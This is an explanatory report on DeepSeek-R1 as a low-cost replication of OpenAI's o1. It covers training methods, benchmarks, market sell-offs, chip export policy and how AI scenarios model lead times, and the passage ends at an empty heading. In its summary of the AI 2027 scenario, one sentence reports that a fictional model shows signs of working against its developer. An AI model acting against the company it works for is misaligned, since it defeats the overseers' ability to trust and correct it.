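# DeepSeek-R1 and the revision of AI scenario assumptions about replication cost

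## What DeepSeek released and why it counted as a replication

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It scored close to o1, a model the American company OpenAI had announced four months earlier, on tests of mathematics, science and programming, and anyone could download it for free. The release drew wide attention from the public and also reached people who write scenarios of AI development, which describe possible futures based on stated assumptions. Scenarios about advanced AI must make assumptions about how long the leading developer stays ahead and how much it costs others to catch up, and R1 provided new evidence on both.

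### Some terms

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text using billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that its developer adjusted during training. Most developers of frontier models, the most capable in the world at a given date, keep the weights private and sell access through an application programming interface (API). Customers send text to the developer's servers and receive text back, paying one price per million tokens sent and a higher price per million tokens the model writes. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and train it further. Many people loosely call such models "open source", although the developer may keep the training data and code private.

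A reasoning model works through a problem in text before it answers, and developers produce this behaviour largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Mathematics and code suit this method because a program can check the answer. Supervised fine-tuning, the older alternative, trains the model to imitate finished examples. Distillation also trains a model by imitation, using the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

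### From o1 to R1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of the problems on that year's AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, with a single attempt at each, while its previous model GPT-4o solved 12%. The company said that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning and that scores rose with both more training and more time spent on each answer, but it disclosed little else about the method. It showed users only a summary of the model's raw working (the "chain of thought") and listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the rest.

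In December 2024, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a conventional language model without special reasoning training, which it compared with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic. *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, a post in the newsletter Second Thoughts, describes the response as muted because the field had already moved on to reasoning models. R1 followed within weeks, 130 days after the o1 announcement.

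That interval of 130 days runs from one public announcement to another, so it doesn't measure how long DeepSeek needed to build a reasoning model from nothing. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek used an R1-series model to teach V3 some of its reasoning, so a version of R1 existed inside the company before V3 came out. Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher whom Second Thoughts consulted, also pointed out that DeepSeek was already pursuing reasoning through reinforcement learning in its 2024 papers.

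OpenAI has deprecated o1, and AWS's *DeepSeek-R1* documentation page for its European cloud lists R1 as a legacy model with an end date of 30 March 2027.

### How DeepSeek trained the models

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. This design is known as a mixture of experts. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, most layers contain 256 specialised blocks, of which the model picks 8 for each token, plus one block that every token passes through. Computation therefore grows with the 37 billion parameters in use, not the full 671 billion. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and put the cost of the final training run at $5.576 million, excluding all earlier research and experiments. V3 also compresses the record of earlier text that a model must hold in memory while it writes.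 DeepSeek introduced this technique in V2 in June 2024, according to *The DeepSeek Series* (Mohanty, 2025), a survey of the company's papers.

The next step was an experiment named R1-Zero. DeepSeek took the V3 base model and applied reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples to imitate. The company's paper on the models, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), sets out the procedure. The model writes a group of answers to each question. A set of rules then gives each answer a reward *r*, for a correct final result and for putting the working in the required place. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, compares each answer with the rest of its group:

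*Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards*

Suppose the model writes four answers to a problem, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If one of the four is right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answer a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with a limit on how far a single update can move the model. Other methods need a second model, typically as large as the first, to estimate how good an answer is. This method instead compares the answers with each other, which saves that compute (computing power, measured in chips and chip-hours).

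The arithmetic also shows why the base model matters. If all four answers are wrong, none differs from the mean and the problem yields no signal. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning works much better on a base model that already gets a fair share of problems right, and that having one as good and cheap as V3 was "most of the difficulty". A company without such a model could not have achieved the same result with the R1 recipe.

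R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose during training from 15.6% to 71.0%, against 74.4% for the September version of o1. Using the majority answer of 64 attempts, R1-Zero scored 86.7% and o1 83.3%. R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, though nobody had set a target for length, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. The model was weaker in programming, with a rating of 1,444 on the contest site Codeforces against o1's 1,843. Its responses were also hard to read and sometimes switched language midway.

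R1 itself was the attempt to keep the reasoning and repair the rest, and DeepSeek built it in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned V3 on a few thousand long worked solutions. Many of these came from R1-Zero, and human annotators and V3 rewrote them into readable prose.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero on this new starting point, with an added reward for staying in one language.
3. It used the resulting model to generate solutions to a large set of problems, kept only the correct ones (about 600,000), added some 200,000 examples of writing, translation and factual questions, and fine-tuned the V3 base model afresh on all of them.
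4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning on every kind of prompt, with separate models to score helpfulness and harmlessness where no rule could.

Much of R1's conversational style comes from the first stage, in which annotators preferred reasoning written in the first person. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the company warns that this style may lead users to trust it more than they should, and that it reflects DeepSeek's engineering more than any human-like intelligence in the model.

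Finally, DeepSeek made six smaller models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, by fine-tuning existing open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, on the 800,000 examples from the third stage. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, the model scored 47.0% on the AIME. The same model scored 72.6% when DeepSeek simply trained it on R1's worked solutions, which also cost far less. DeepSeek cautioned that going beyond what existing models can do may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

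### R1 beside o1

The table gives scores that DeepSeek published in *DeepSeek-R1* for V3, R1 and the December 2024 version of o1. All are percentages except the Codeforces rating.

| Test | What it measures | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems of mixed difficulty | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Expert-level science questions | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
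| MMLU | General knowledge, multiple choice | 88.5 | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| DROP | Reasoning over a passage of text | 91.6 | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 36.2 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 1,134 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Code editing in several languages | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |

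R1 and o1 perform about equally well. Epoch AI counted o1 ahead on 6 of 11 shared measures, but DeepSeek had listed Codeforces twice, as a rating and as a percentile. Counting it once leaves each model ahead on five. Some of the gaps are meaningless. R1's 0.6-point lead on the 15-question AIME, for example, is less than a tenth of one question. The large gaps favour o1, especially on SimpleQA, where reinforcement learning on checkable problems added little to V3's existing knowledge.

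DeepSeek copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports rather than running the model itself, because access to o1 from mainland China was difficult, so the test conditions may differ. Developers also tend to publish the tests that flatter their own models, which is why Epoch AI expected o1 to be somewhat better overall. Second Thoughts reported a consensus among early users that R1 was mostly a little weaker than o1 and well ahead of anything outside OpenAI's reasoning line, but lacked some features that business customers expect. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model on 24 January in the ranking that corrects for style.

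R1 and o1 differed far more in their release terms than in their scores. DeepSeek (2025) released R1 under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence, and stated that customers could use the model's outputs to train other models. It charged $0.55 per million input tokens ($0.14 for input already stored on its servers) and $2.19 per million output tokens through its API. OpenAI's *o1 Preview* page lists prices of $15 and $60, about 27 times as much, and Willison (2025) confirms in *OpenAI platform* that the full o1 cost the same.

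Price is weak evidence of cost, though, and observers disagreed about why R1 was priced so far below o1. Epoch AI attributed the gap mostly to OpenAI's large margins and DeepSeek's thin ones. Second Thoughts doubted that margins could explain so much, and suspected that DeepSeek had made real efficiency gains by fitting its software closely to its own data centres. The same post cites an investor's observation that a Google reasoning model already sold for a seventh of R1's price, which suggests that the gap reflects OpenAI's high prices at least as much as DeepSeek's low ones.

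### What R1 repeated, and what was new

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in a post quoted in Second Thoughts that R1 "essentially replicates what OpenAI has done with o1". R1 was a replication in the sense that DeepSeek reached the same kind of capability without o1's weights or full recipe, which no outsider had. It started from what OpenAI had made public, which was that the approach worked, roughly what it consisted of, and how good the results were. In Hendrycks's view, OpenAI's proof of concept "did most of the heavy lifting", since a team that knows which direction to take and which dead ends to avoid can fill in the rest by tinkering. His example of a dead end was Monte Carlo tree search, the technique behind the Go program AlphaGo. DeepSeek's experience fits this example less well, because it did try tree search, found that it did not scale, and wrote up the failure.

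Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek published the weights, the training stages, the reward rules and two failed approaches, and it let users see R1's entire chain of thought. Other developers could train on this reasoning, and 800,000 examples had been enough to turn ordinary base models into competent reasoners. Epoch AI thought this was probably why OpenAI kept its own chains of thought secret. DeepSeek withheld some details, so Epoch AI had to take the batch size from an older DeepSeek paper to estimate the compute used to train R1-Zero. Still, a competent team with a strong base model now had most of what it needed to train a similar model, and others could download R1.

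The release called three assumptions into question for scenario writers. One was how long a lead would last. A developer that reached a new capability first might have expected to hold it alone for some time, but DeepSeek, with far fewer resources, publicly released a near equivalent within 130 days. Amodei thought this situation was temporary. He argued that reasoning training was so new that it was still cheap and several companies could afford it, but that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as everyone spent more.

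Another was replication cost, meaning what a developer spends to match a capability that another has already shown. Second Thoughts recalls that before R1, people seriously discussed single training runs that would cost $100 billion by 2027. If getting near the frontier takes that much money, a scenario needs to follow only a handful of companies. R1 suggested that matching a capability might cost much less than reaching it first, though how much less depends on which costs are counted.

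The remaining assumption was about who supplies open models. Until December 2024, the leading open-weight model was Llama 3.3, from the American company Meta. V3 overtook it and R1 widened the margin, so the strongest open-weight model now came from China.

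## How markets and governments reacted

Investors took a week to react to R1. Most of the fall in share prices came between the market close on Friday 24 January 2025 and the close on Monday 27 January. Over that weekend, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) dates the peak of mainstream attention to 27 January.

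Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use, lost 17% of its value that day, or about $590 billion. Nusca (2025) reported in Fortune that no company in US history had lost so much in a day. Several other chipmakers fell by more than 10%. According to the investment firm T. Rowe Price (2025), the losses extended to energy, utility and industrial companies that earn money from data centres.

DeepSeek had published the cost figure behind the alarm a month earlier, with V3 in December 2024, and share prices had hardly responded. By late January many more people had used a DeepSeek product and read outside analyses of it. The timing of the sell-off therefore reflects when investors started paying attention more than when the evidence on cost changed.

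### Two sell-offs compared

Taboga (2026) of the Bank of Italy, in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared the January sell-off with another in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3. His figures come from ordinary share prices and indices, including SOX, an index of large semiconductor companies.

| | R1: 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3: 15–17 July 2026 |
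|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Zhipu AI | n/a | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | n/a | −17.1% |

Each figure is the change between the closing prices on the first and last dates, so the January column covers one trading day and the July column covers two. The broad US indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies fell most. In January 2025 it was the chipmakers, while Meta and Amazon, which spend heavily on chips, rose slightly. In July 2026 it was Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that compete with Moonshot.

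Taboga describes these falls but doesn't claim that the two releases caused them. He chose the dates after the event, from market commentary, and didn't adjust for other news. Companies were publishing quarterly results in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also marking down chip shares generally while the war between the United States and Iran flared up again. Other news can push prices up as well as down, so he warns that the releases could have had a larger effect than the falls show. If good results lifted Nvidia in those two July days, K3 may have lowered its share price by more than 4.6%.

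This caution applies most to the July figures. According to Mint's *China’s moonshot AI adds to chip investors’ worries*, a Wall Street Journal story, the same semiconductor index lost 10% over the week. Taboga's 5.8% covers only Thursday and Friday, so the index had already fallen 4% to 5% before Moonshot announced anything. Investors quoted in the story also blamed profit-taking before company results, a shift of money into other industries, and heavy borrowing by small investors to bet on technology shares.

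A more formal study of the January episode reaches a similar picture and adds the companies that use AI. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, measured abnormal returns, a standard tool for separating the effect of an event from ordinary market movements:

*abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the share's usual relation to the market, to company size and to valuation*

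Zhao added up these daily differences from 21 to 28 January. She left AI developers and their hardware suppliers out of the main sample and divided the other listed US companies by how often their managers had mentioned generative AI on earnings calls in 2023 and 2024. The companies whose managers mentioned it most gained about 1.2% relative to the rest, or roughly $200 billion across 733 firms. The AI developers and hardware suppliers lost 4.6% on average.

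Zhao attributes the gains to a free, downloadable model lowering the cost of adopting AI and letting companies keep sensitive data on their own machines. Consistent with this explanation, the gains were larger among firms short of finance and firms with trade secrets or customer data to protect. Other news during the six trading days, including the first days of a new US administration, could also have affected the results, but Zhao repeated the test with companies that talked about tariffs or the presidential election and found no comparable effect. Companies that had discussed AI more were clearly more likely to mention adopting open models afterwards, but the rise in analysts' profit forecasts for them fell short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The paper is also preliminary.

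On these numbers, investors expected some of the value of AI to move from the companies that sell it to the companies that use it, but the estimated gain for users was about a third of what Nvidia alone lost on 27 January.

### Why chip demand rose anyway

Fortune (2025) reported on the morning of the sell-off that a cheap model running on less advanced chips had cast doubt on Nvidia's valuation. Taboga explains that analysts had forecast chip sales, and the data-centre spending that depends on them, on the assumption that frontier models need enormous amounts of compute. If a company could train and run a comparable model with a small fraction of that compute, the forecasts were too high.

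The argument depends on a simple relation:

*compute needed = amount of AI work × compute per unit of work*

R1 was evidence that the compute needed per answer could fall. Total demand for chips falls with it only if the number of answers grows more slowly. If each answer needs a tenth of the compute it used to and people ask for five times as many answers, developers need half as many chips. If people ask for twenty times as many, developers need twice as many chips. Economists call the second outcome the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

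The day after the crash, *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff* (Confino, 2025) reported that market professionals thought the reaction was overdone. In *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argued that cheaper training would bring more projects into the market and that demand for powerful chips would keep growing. He added that running a model for millions of users takes a great deal of compute even when training it does not.

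Nvidia's revenue and planned data-centre spending kept rising after the market crash that followed DeepSeek-R1's release. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to Taboga. A Barron's story carried by Mint (2026) a year after the crash cites forecasts collected by Goldman Sachs, which put capital spending by the largest data-centre companies at around $400 billion in 2025 and more than $520 billion in 2026. The 2026 forecast soon proved too low. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon alone had raised their plans for that year to $725 billion after their first-quarter results.

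Usage grew even faster. Taboga estimates that OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models, handled 0.53 trillion tokens a week when R1 came out and 58 trillion a week in July 2026. Part of this growth came from OpenRouter itself becoming more popular, so it doesn't represent the whole industry. The closed models of the four leading American developers lost share on OpenRouter but still processed nearly forty times as many tokens as before.

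The forecast failed partly because investors misread the evidence. According to Barron's, they took DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for a single training run as a sign that expensive Nvidia chips were becoming obsolete. According to Tufts University's *What We've Learned from the DeepSeek AI Shock, a Year Later*, the cost of running AI models was already collapsing across the industry, and DeepSeek's reduction was part of that trend. Reasoning models also use far more tokens per question than conventional ones, so they raised the compute needed for each answer even as the price per token fell. American developers meanwhile spent what they saved on larger models. Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both released in late 2025, improved with more training compute.

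Taboga calls the outcome the Jevons paradox in practice. The figures refute the prediction that chip demand would fall, but they don't show that cheaper AI caused the rise. Companies might have spent as much without DeepSeek, because they expected larger models to keep improving.

Investors who sold Nvidia treated evidence about replication cost as evidence about the cost of being at the frontier, but the frontier cost kept rising. Scenario writers could make the same mistake. A scenario can have followers replicating models cheaply while leaders spend record amounts, which is roughly what happened in 2025 and 2026.

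### What Kimi K3's price signalled

Beijing-based Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and this time investors reacted almost immediately. K3 resembled R1 in that it was a Chinese model close to the frontier whose developer promised to publish the weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times that of R1. The company acknowledged that K3 still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then the two strongest models that customers could buy. The testing company Artificial Analysis placed K3 third on its index of model performance, behind the same two.

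The main difference was the price. Moonshot set K3's price at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, against $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even this modest gap overstates the saving, because K3 used about 130 million output tokens to complete Artificial Analysis's tests and the median model used about 63 million. Taboga therefore compares the cost of running the whole set of tests:

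| Model | Developer | Output price per million tokens | Cost of the full test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu AI | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $6.00 | $640 |

K3 completed the tests for 29% less than GPT-5.6 Sol but generated text about half as fast. It cost more than three times as much as the cheaper models in the table. None of these price gaps resembles the one between R1 and o1.

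Moonshot released K3's weights later in July, but this didn't bring the price down either, at least at first. When anyone may host a model, competition should push its price towards the cost of renting the chips, as Taboga points out for R1. However, Willison (2026) found seven companies offering K3 through OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. One possible reason is that such a large model costs about that much to run. Another is that Moonshot requires hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million over twelve months to reach a separate agreement with it, whereas DeepSeek let anyone sell access to R1.

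Taboga concludes that R1's low price suggested to investors that AI might need less compute than they had assumed, whereas K3 showed them that one more company could supply a near-frontier model at roughly the going rate. K3's release mattered most to companies already selling similar models. Zhipu, which had offered the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 appeared, lost over a third of its value in two days. Alibaba and Tencent also publish strong open models, but they have other large businesses, and their shares barely moved.

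Not every investor drew this distinction. The Wall Street Journal story describes renewed worry in July about corporate spending on the AI build-out, much the same fear as in January 2025. International Business Times' *Moonshot AIs New Kimi K3 Model Sends Shockwaves Through Global Markets* reported that shares fell 7% at the chip manufacturer TSMC, despite a 77% rise in its quarterly operating profit, and 9% at SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI. The same article described K3 as matching Western systems at a fraction of their operating cost, but K3's prices don't support that claim. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) described a "slightly lower cost". Some of the selling in July probably came from investors who remembered DeepSeek and expected a repeat.

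The model's weights were free, but running it still required chips. Within days of the launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand exceeded what its servers could handle.

K3's price, like R1's, is weak evidence of what the model cost to develop, so K3 is more relevant to the assumption about who supplies strong open models than to replication cost.

### Restrictions on DeepSeek

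Some government responses concerned DeepSeek's app and the data it collected, and others concerned the chips that Chinese developers could buy. Officials named DeepSeek far more often in the responses about its app and data.

Donald Trump, who had taken office on the day R1 came out, told House Republicans in Florida on the evening of the sell-off that DeepSeek's release should be a "wake-up call" for American industry. He also described cheaper methods as good news, since American companies could use them too. Two days later, his nominee for commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told senators at his confirmation hearing that DeepSeek had relied on Nvidia chips and found ways around US controls, and that this had to end.

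Governments based their first binding measures on concerns other than replication cost. On 30 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company replied that European law did not apply to it. Taiwan and the US state of Texas barred the app from government devices within days. Australia ordered the removal of DeepSeek products from federal government systems on 4 February, as Taboga records, and the Czech government adopted a similar restriction for its state administration in July. In South Korea, new downloads stopped in mid-February while DeepSeek dealt with the privacy regulator's objections, and they resumed in late April.

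All these measures targeted DeepSeek because officials worried about where users' data went and whether the Chinese state could obtain it. They would have worried equally about a weaker app with as many users, so the bans are not evidence that governments had changed their view of how far China lagged or how much a model costs. The bans also don't address companies that run R1 on their own servers, which sends no data to China. Taboga argues that rules should treat such use differently from DeepSeek's own service.

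On 16 April 2025 the bipartisan House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report entitled *DeepSeek Unmasked*. It accused the company of sending Americans' data to China, censoring answers to suit the Chinese government, copying American models through distillation, and using Nvidia chips that US rules kept out of China. The last two charges bear directly on replication cost, because a company that copied other models' outputs or obtained restricted chips would not have matched the leaders entirely with its own resources. The report is a political document with policy aims, and its charges are not court findings.

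Legislation moved more slowly. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025 with support from both parties, would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI from developers in countries the US treats as adversaries, with some exceptions. It would cover Chinese developers generally, not just DeepSeek. According to Taboga, Congress had not passed it by August 2026.

### US chip controls after R1

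The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia designed the H800, the chip DeepSeek used to train V3, to comply with the first limits, but the United States restricted the H800 too a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, which does fewer calculations per second but has plenty of fast memory and is well suited to running trained models. When R1 was released, the H20 was the strongest Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could legally buy.

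Washington took five main decisions on these controls between January 2025 and January 2026.

| Date | Decision | Reason officials gave | DeepSeek cited as the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which set limits on chip exports country by country across the world | Keeping the most advanced AI in the United States and allied countries | No; the rule came out a week before R1 |
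| April 2025 | The Trump administration required a licence to sell the H20 to China | The risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer | No, although lawmakers who wanted the restriction had cited it |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department withdrew the diffusion rule before companies had to comply | The burden on American companies and harm to relations with the countries it limited | No |
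| July–August 2025 | The administration allowed H20 sales again, in return for 15% of the revenue | Trade negotiations with China, and keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology | No |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Trump allowed sales of the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government, and the Commerce Department changed its licensing rules to match | American jobs, manufacturing and tax revenue | No |

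The H20 restriction of April 2025 is the most plausible candidate for a response to R1. At the end of January, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House Select Committee cited DeepSeek in a letter asking the national security adviser, Mike Waltz, to consider controls on the H20. Lutnick, who had complained to senators about DeepSeek's chips, ran the Commerce Department when it imposed the licence requirement. But the government gave Nvidia a different reason, the risk that the chips would be used in supercomputers, which Nvidia reported to investors on 15 April. The committee's report on DeepSeek came out the following day, too late to have prompted the decision. R1 can fairly be said to have added to the pressure for the restriction, but there is no official statement that it played a larger role.

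The Biden administration finished the diffusion rule before R1's public release, so it was not part of the American response to R1. Atalan criticised the rule in his commentary on R1 for placing 150 countries in a middle group with limited access to advanced chips.

After April 2025 most of the changes loosened the controls. Within nine months the Trump administration had reopened H20 sales and then approved a much more powerful chip, the H200, though one might have expected tighter controls if R1 had persuaded it that Chinese developers were dangerously close. Commentators drew opposite conclusions from R1 about whether the controls worked, and the administration cited trade and revenue as reasons for its decisions. Chinese demand for the chips was strong. Barron's repeated a report that Alibaba and ByteDance had each privately expressed interest in more than 200,000 H200s.

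For scenarios, the number of reversals in chip policy may matter more than the direction of the changes. In twelve months the government issued and withdrew a worldwide rule, and blocked and then allowed a chip. A forecast made in early 2025 that assumed chip policy would stay constant for several years would have been wrong within three months, regardless of its assumptions about DeepSeek.

Kimi K3 brought the subject back in July 2026. International Business Times, citing Bloomberg, reported that the model had cast doubt on the assumption that chip restrictions would seriously slow Chinese AI. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, described three questions that occupied officials and analysts in the days after the release, none of them about chip sales to China: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese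 open-weight models inside the United States, and how to persuade other countries to adopt American AI.

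## What scenarios assumed before R1 and what they assume now

Readers can compare the assumptions in scenarios published before January 2025 with those in later ones, but a difference alone doesn't show that R1 caused it. Between 2023 and 2026, models improved a great deal, the US government rewrote its chip rules several times, and most of the later scenarios came from different authors with different aims. It is fair to credit R1 with a revision only where the author names R1 as the reason.

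### Three scenarios from before R1

In October 2023, the UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030. Each makes different assumptions about several uncertainties, including who will own the most capable systems and how freely others will be able to use them. In one scenario, open models that can act with little supervision appear in the late 2020s. In another, AI makes much less progress than people had hoped. The report includes no prediction of how long any country or company would stay ahead.

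Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was far more definite in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He extrapolated the growth in training compute and expected the largest AI data centres to cost hundreds of billions of dollars each by 2028 and more than a trillion by 2030. He thought China could still compete by building power plants and chip factories faster than the United States and by stealing methods and weights from American developers, whose security he considered poor. He therefore treated the length of the lead as a matter for American policy. He thought a two-year lead would give the leader time to make its systems safe, while a two-month lead would leave none.

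Aschenbrenner also expected open models to find it harder to compete, because the leading developers had stopped publishing their methods. R1 is evidence against that argument, because DeepSeek matched o1 within months despite OpenAI's secrecy. But one case doesn't refute the forecast, since later methods may be harder to guess from outside.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who also used to work at OpenAI, wrote scenarios both before and after R1, so his work is the nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison by one author. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes his first scenario, from August 2021, as a lower-effort exercise that got many things wrong. The 2021 scenario did anticipate $100 million training runs and sweeping American controls on AI chips, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Kokotajlo therefore expected frontier costs to rise and China's access to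 chips to be restricted three and a half years before R1.

### A lead measured in months

The second scenario, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows AI development from the middle of that year through 2027 and then splits into two endings. They based it on trend extrapolations, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and they present it as one possible future among many. In November 2025 they added a note clarifying that, at publication, 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work), but their median forecasts were somewhat later.

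The story centres on OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are "3–9 months behind". The leading Chinese company is DeepCent. In a note, Kokotajlo and Lifland name DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba as Chinese companies with strong AGI projects and say they invented DeepCent to avoid singling one out.

By mid-2026 DeepCent trails OpenBrain's best models by about six months. China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, equivalent to three million Nvidia H100 chips and twice what it had a year before. Just over half of the increase comes from Chinese factories, 30% from smuggling, and the rest from legal imports of weaker chips such as the H20.

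The Chinese leadership then decides to make AI a national priority. It requires the country's AI companies to share research findings and, over the following year, data and compute. Almost half of China's AI compute soon goes to a collective led by DeepCent, and more than 80% of new chips go to a single site beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

Pooling compute doesn't close the gap, because OpenBrain is using its own models to speed up its research, so Chinese spies plan to steal a model's weights. They expect to succeed only once, since OpenBrain would tighten its security afterwards, so they have to choose between taking the current model and waiting for a better one. In February 2027 they steal the weights of Agent-2, a file of about three terabytes. They use an insider's credentials to get into about 25 servers and copy about 4% of the file from each. The active part of the operation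 takes less than two hours.

DeepSeek trained R1 to match an ability that OpenAI had announced, whereas DeepCent obtains the stolen Agent-2 and wants it mainly as a research tool. Agent-2 can triple the speed at which OpenBrain improves its algorithms, and DeepCent hopes for a similar boost.

By August 2027, DeepCent has trained the stolen model further but is advancing at only half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has 10% of the world's compute and OpenBrain has 20%. DeepCent is two months behind. AI multiplies the speed of algorithmic research by 25 at OpenBrain and by 10 at DeepCent.

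At 25 times the normal speed, OpenBrain's two-month lead would be worth about four years of ordinary algorithmic research. A lag in months is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how fast the leader is moving, and in this story that speed changes every few months. A six-month lag meant something fairly stable between 2024 and 2026, but by late 2027 in the story it would be an enormous gap.

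The characters' decisions also depend on the lag. OpenBrain's safety team asks for a pause when it finds signs that the newest model is working against the company, but the managers hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind. The same evidence might well have persuaded them with a two-year lead. Anyone who changes the assumed lag in such a scenario also has to reconsider these decisions.

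AI 2027 assumes that frontier models stay expensive to build. In the scenario, OpenBrain has spent $100 billion on a network of data centres by late 2025, and it trains its next model with 4 × 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications), 200 times as many as GPT-4 took. The scenario also assumes that older capabilities quickly become cheap. One note cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price customers pay for a given level of capability falls about fiftyfold a year. R1 is consistent with both assumptions.

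### R1 as a yardstick

The scenario's clearest reference to R1 is a note on DeepCent's six-month lag, in which Kokotajlo and Lifland offer R1 for comparison. Counting from o1's full release in December 2024, they put R1 about a month behind. But they argue that the true gap was wider, because OpenAI had probably worked on o1 for many months and presumably had a model about as good as R1 a few months before o1 launched.

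The correction is reasonable, but it covers only OpenAI. DeepSeek also had a private version of R1 before the release. Allowing for private work on both sides moves the estimate back towards the 130 days, a little over four months, between the two public announcements. A six-month lag in mid-2026 therefore implies that China had fallen somewhat further behind since R1, which fits the scenario's assumption that compute matters a great deal.

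The comparison also mixes the lag between public releases, which is all outsiders can measure, with the lag between companies' best models, public or private. By 2027 OpenBrain is keeping its best models to itself. It never releases the original Agent-2, and it releases Agent-3 only as a smaller, cheaper version. Trailing American companies release models in July 2027 that approach what OpenBrain had privately in January. If leaders start to withhold their best systems, a follower can match every public model and still be well behind.

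None of this shows that R1 changed the authors' minds about the lag between the United States and China. They treat R1 as a data point and give no earlier figure that it led them to replace. They wrote a complete first version and scrapped it, and a draft from 2024 might settle the question. The dated corrections they have since added to the main story concern when AI will reach certain abilities, not the lag.

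### The dispute over open models

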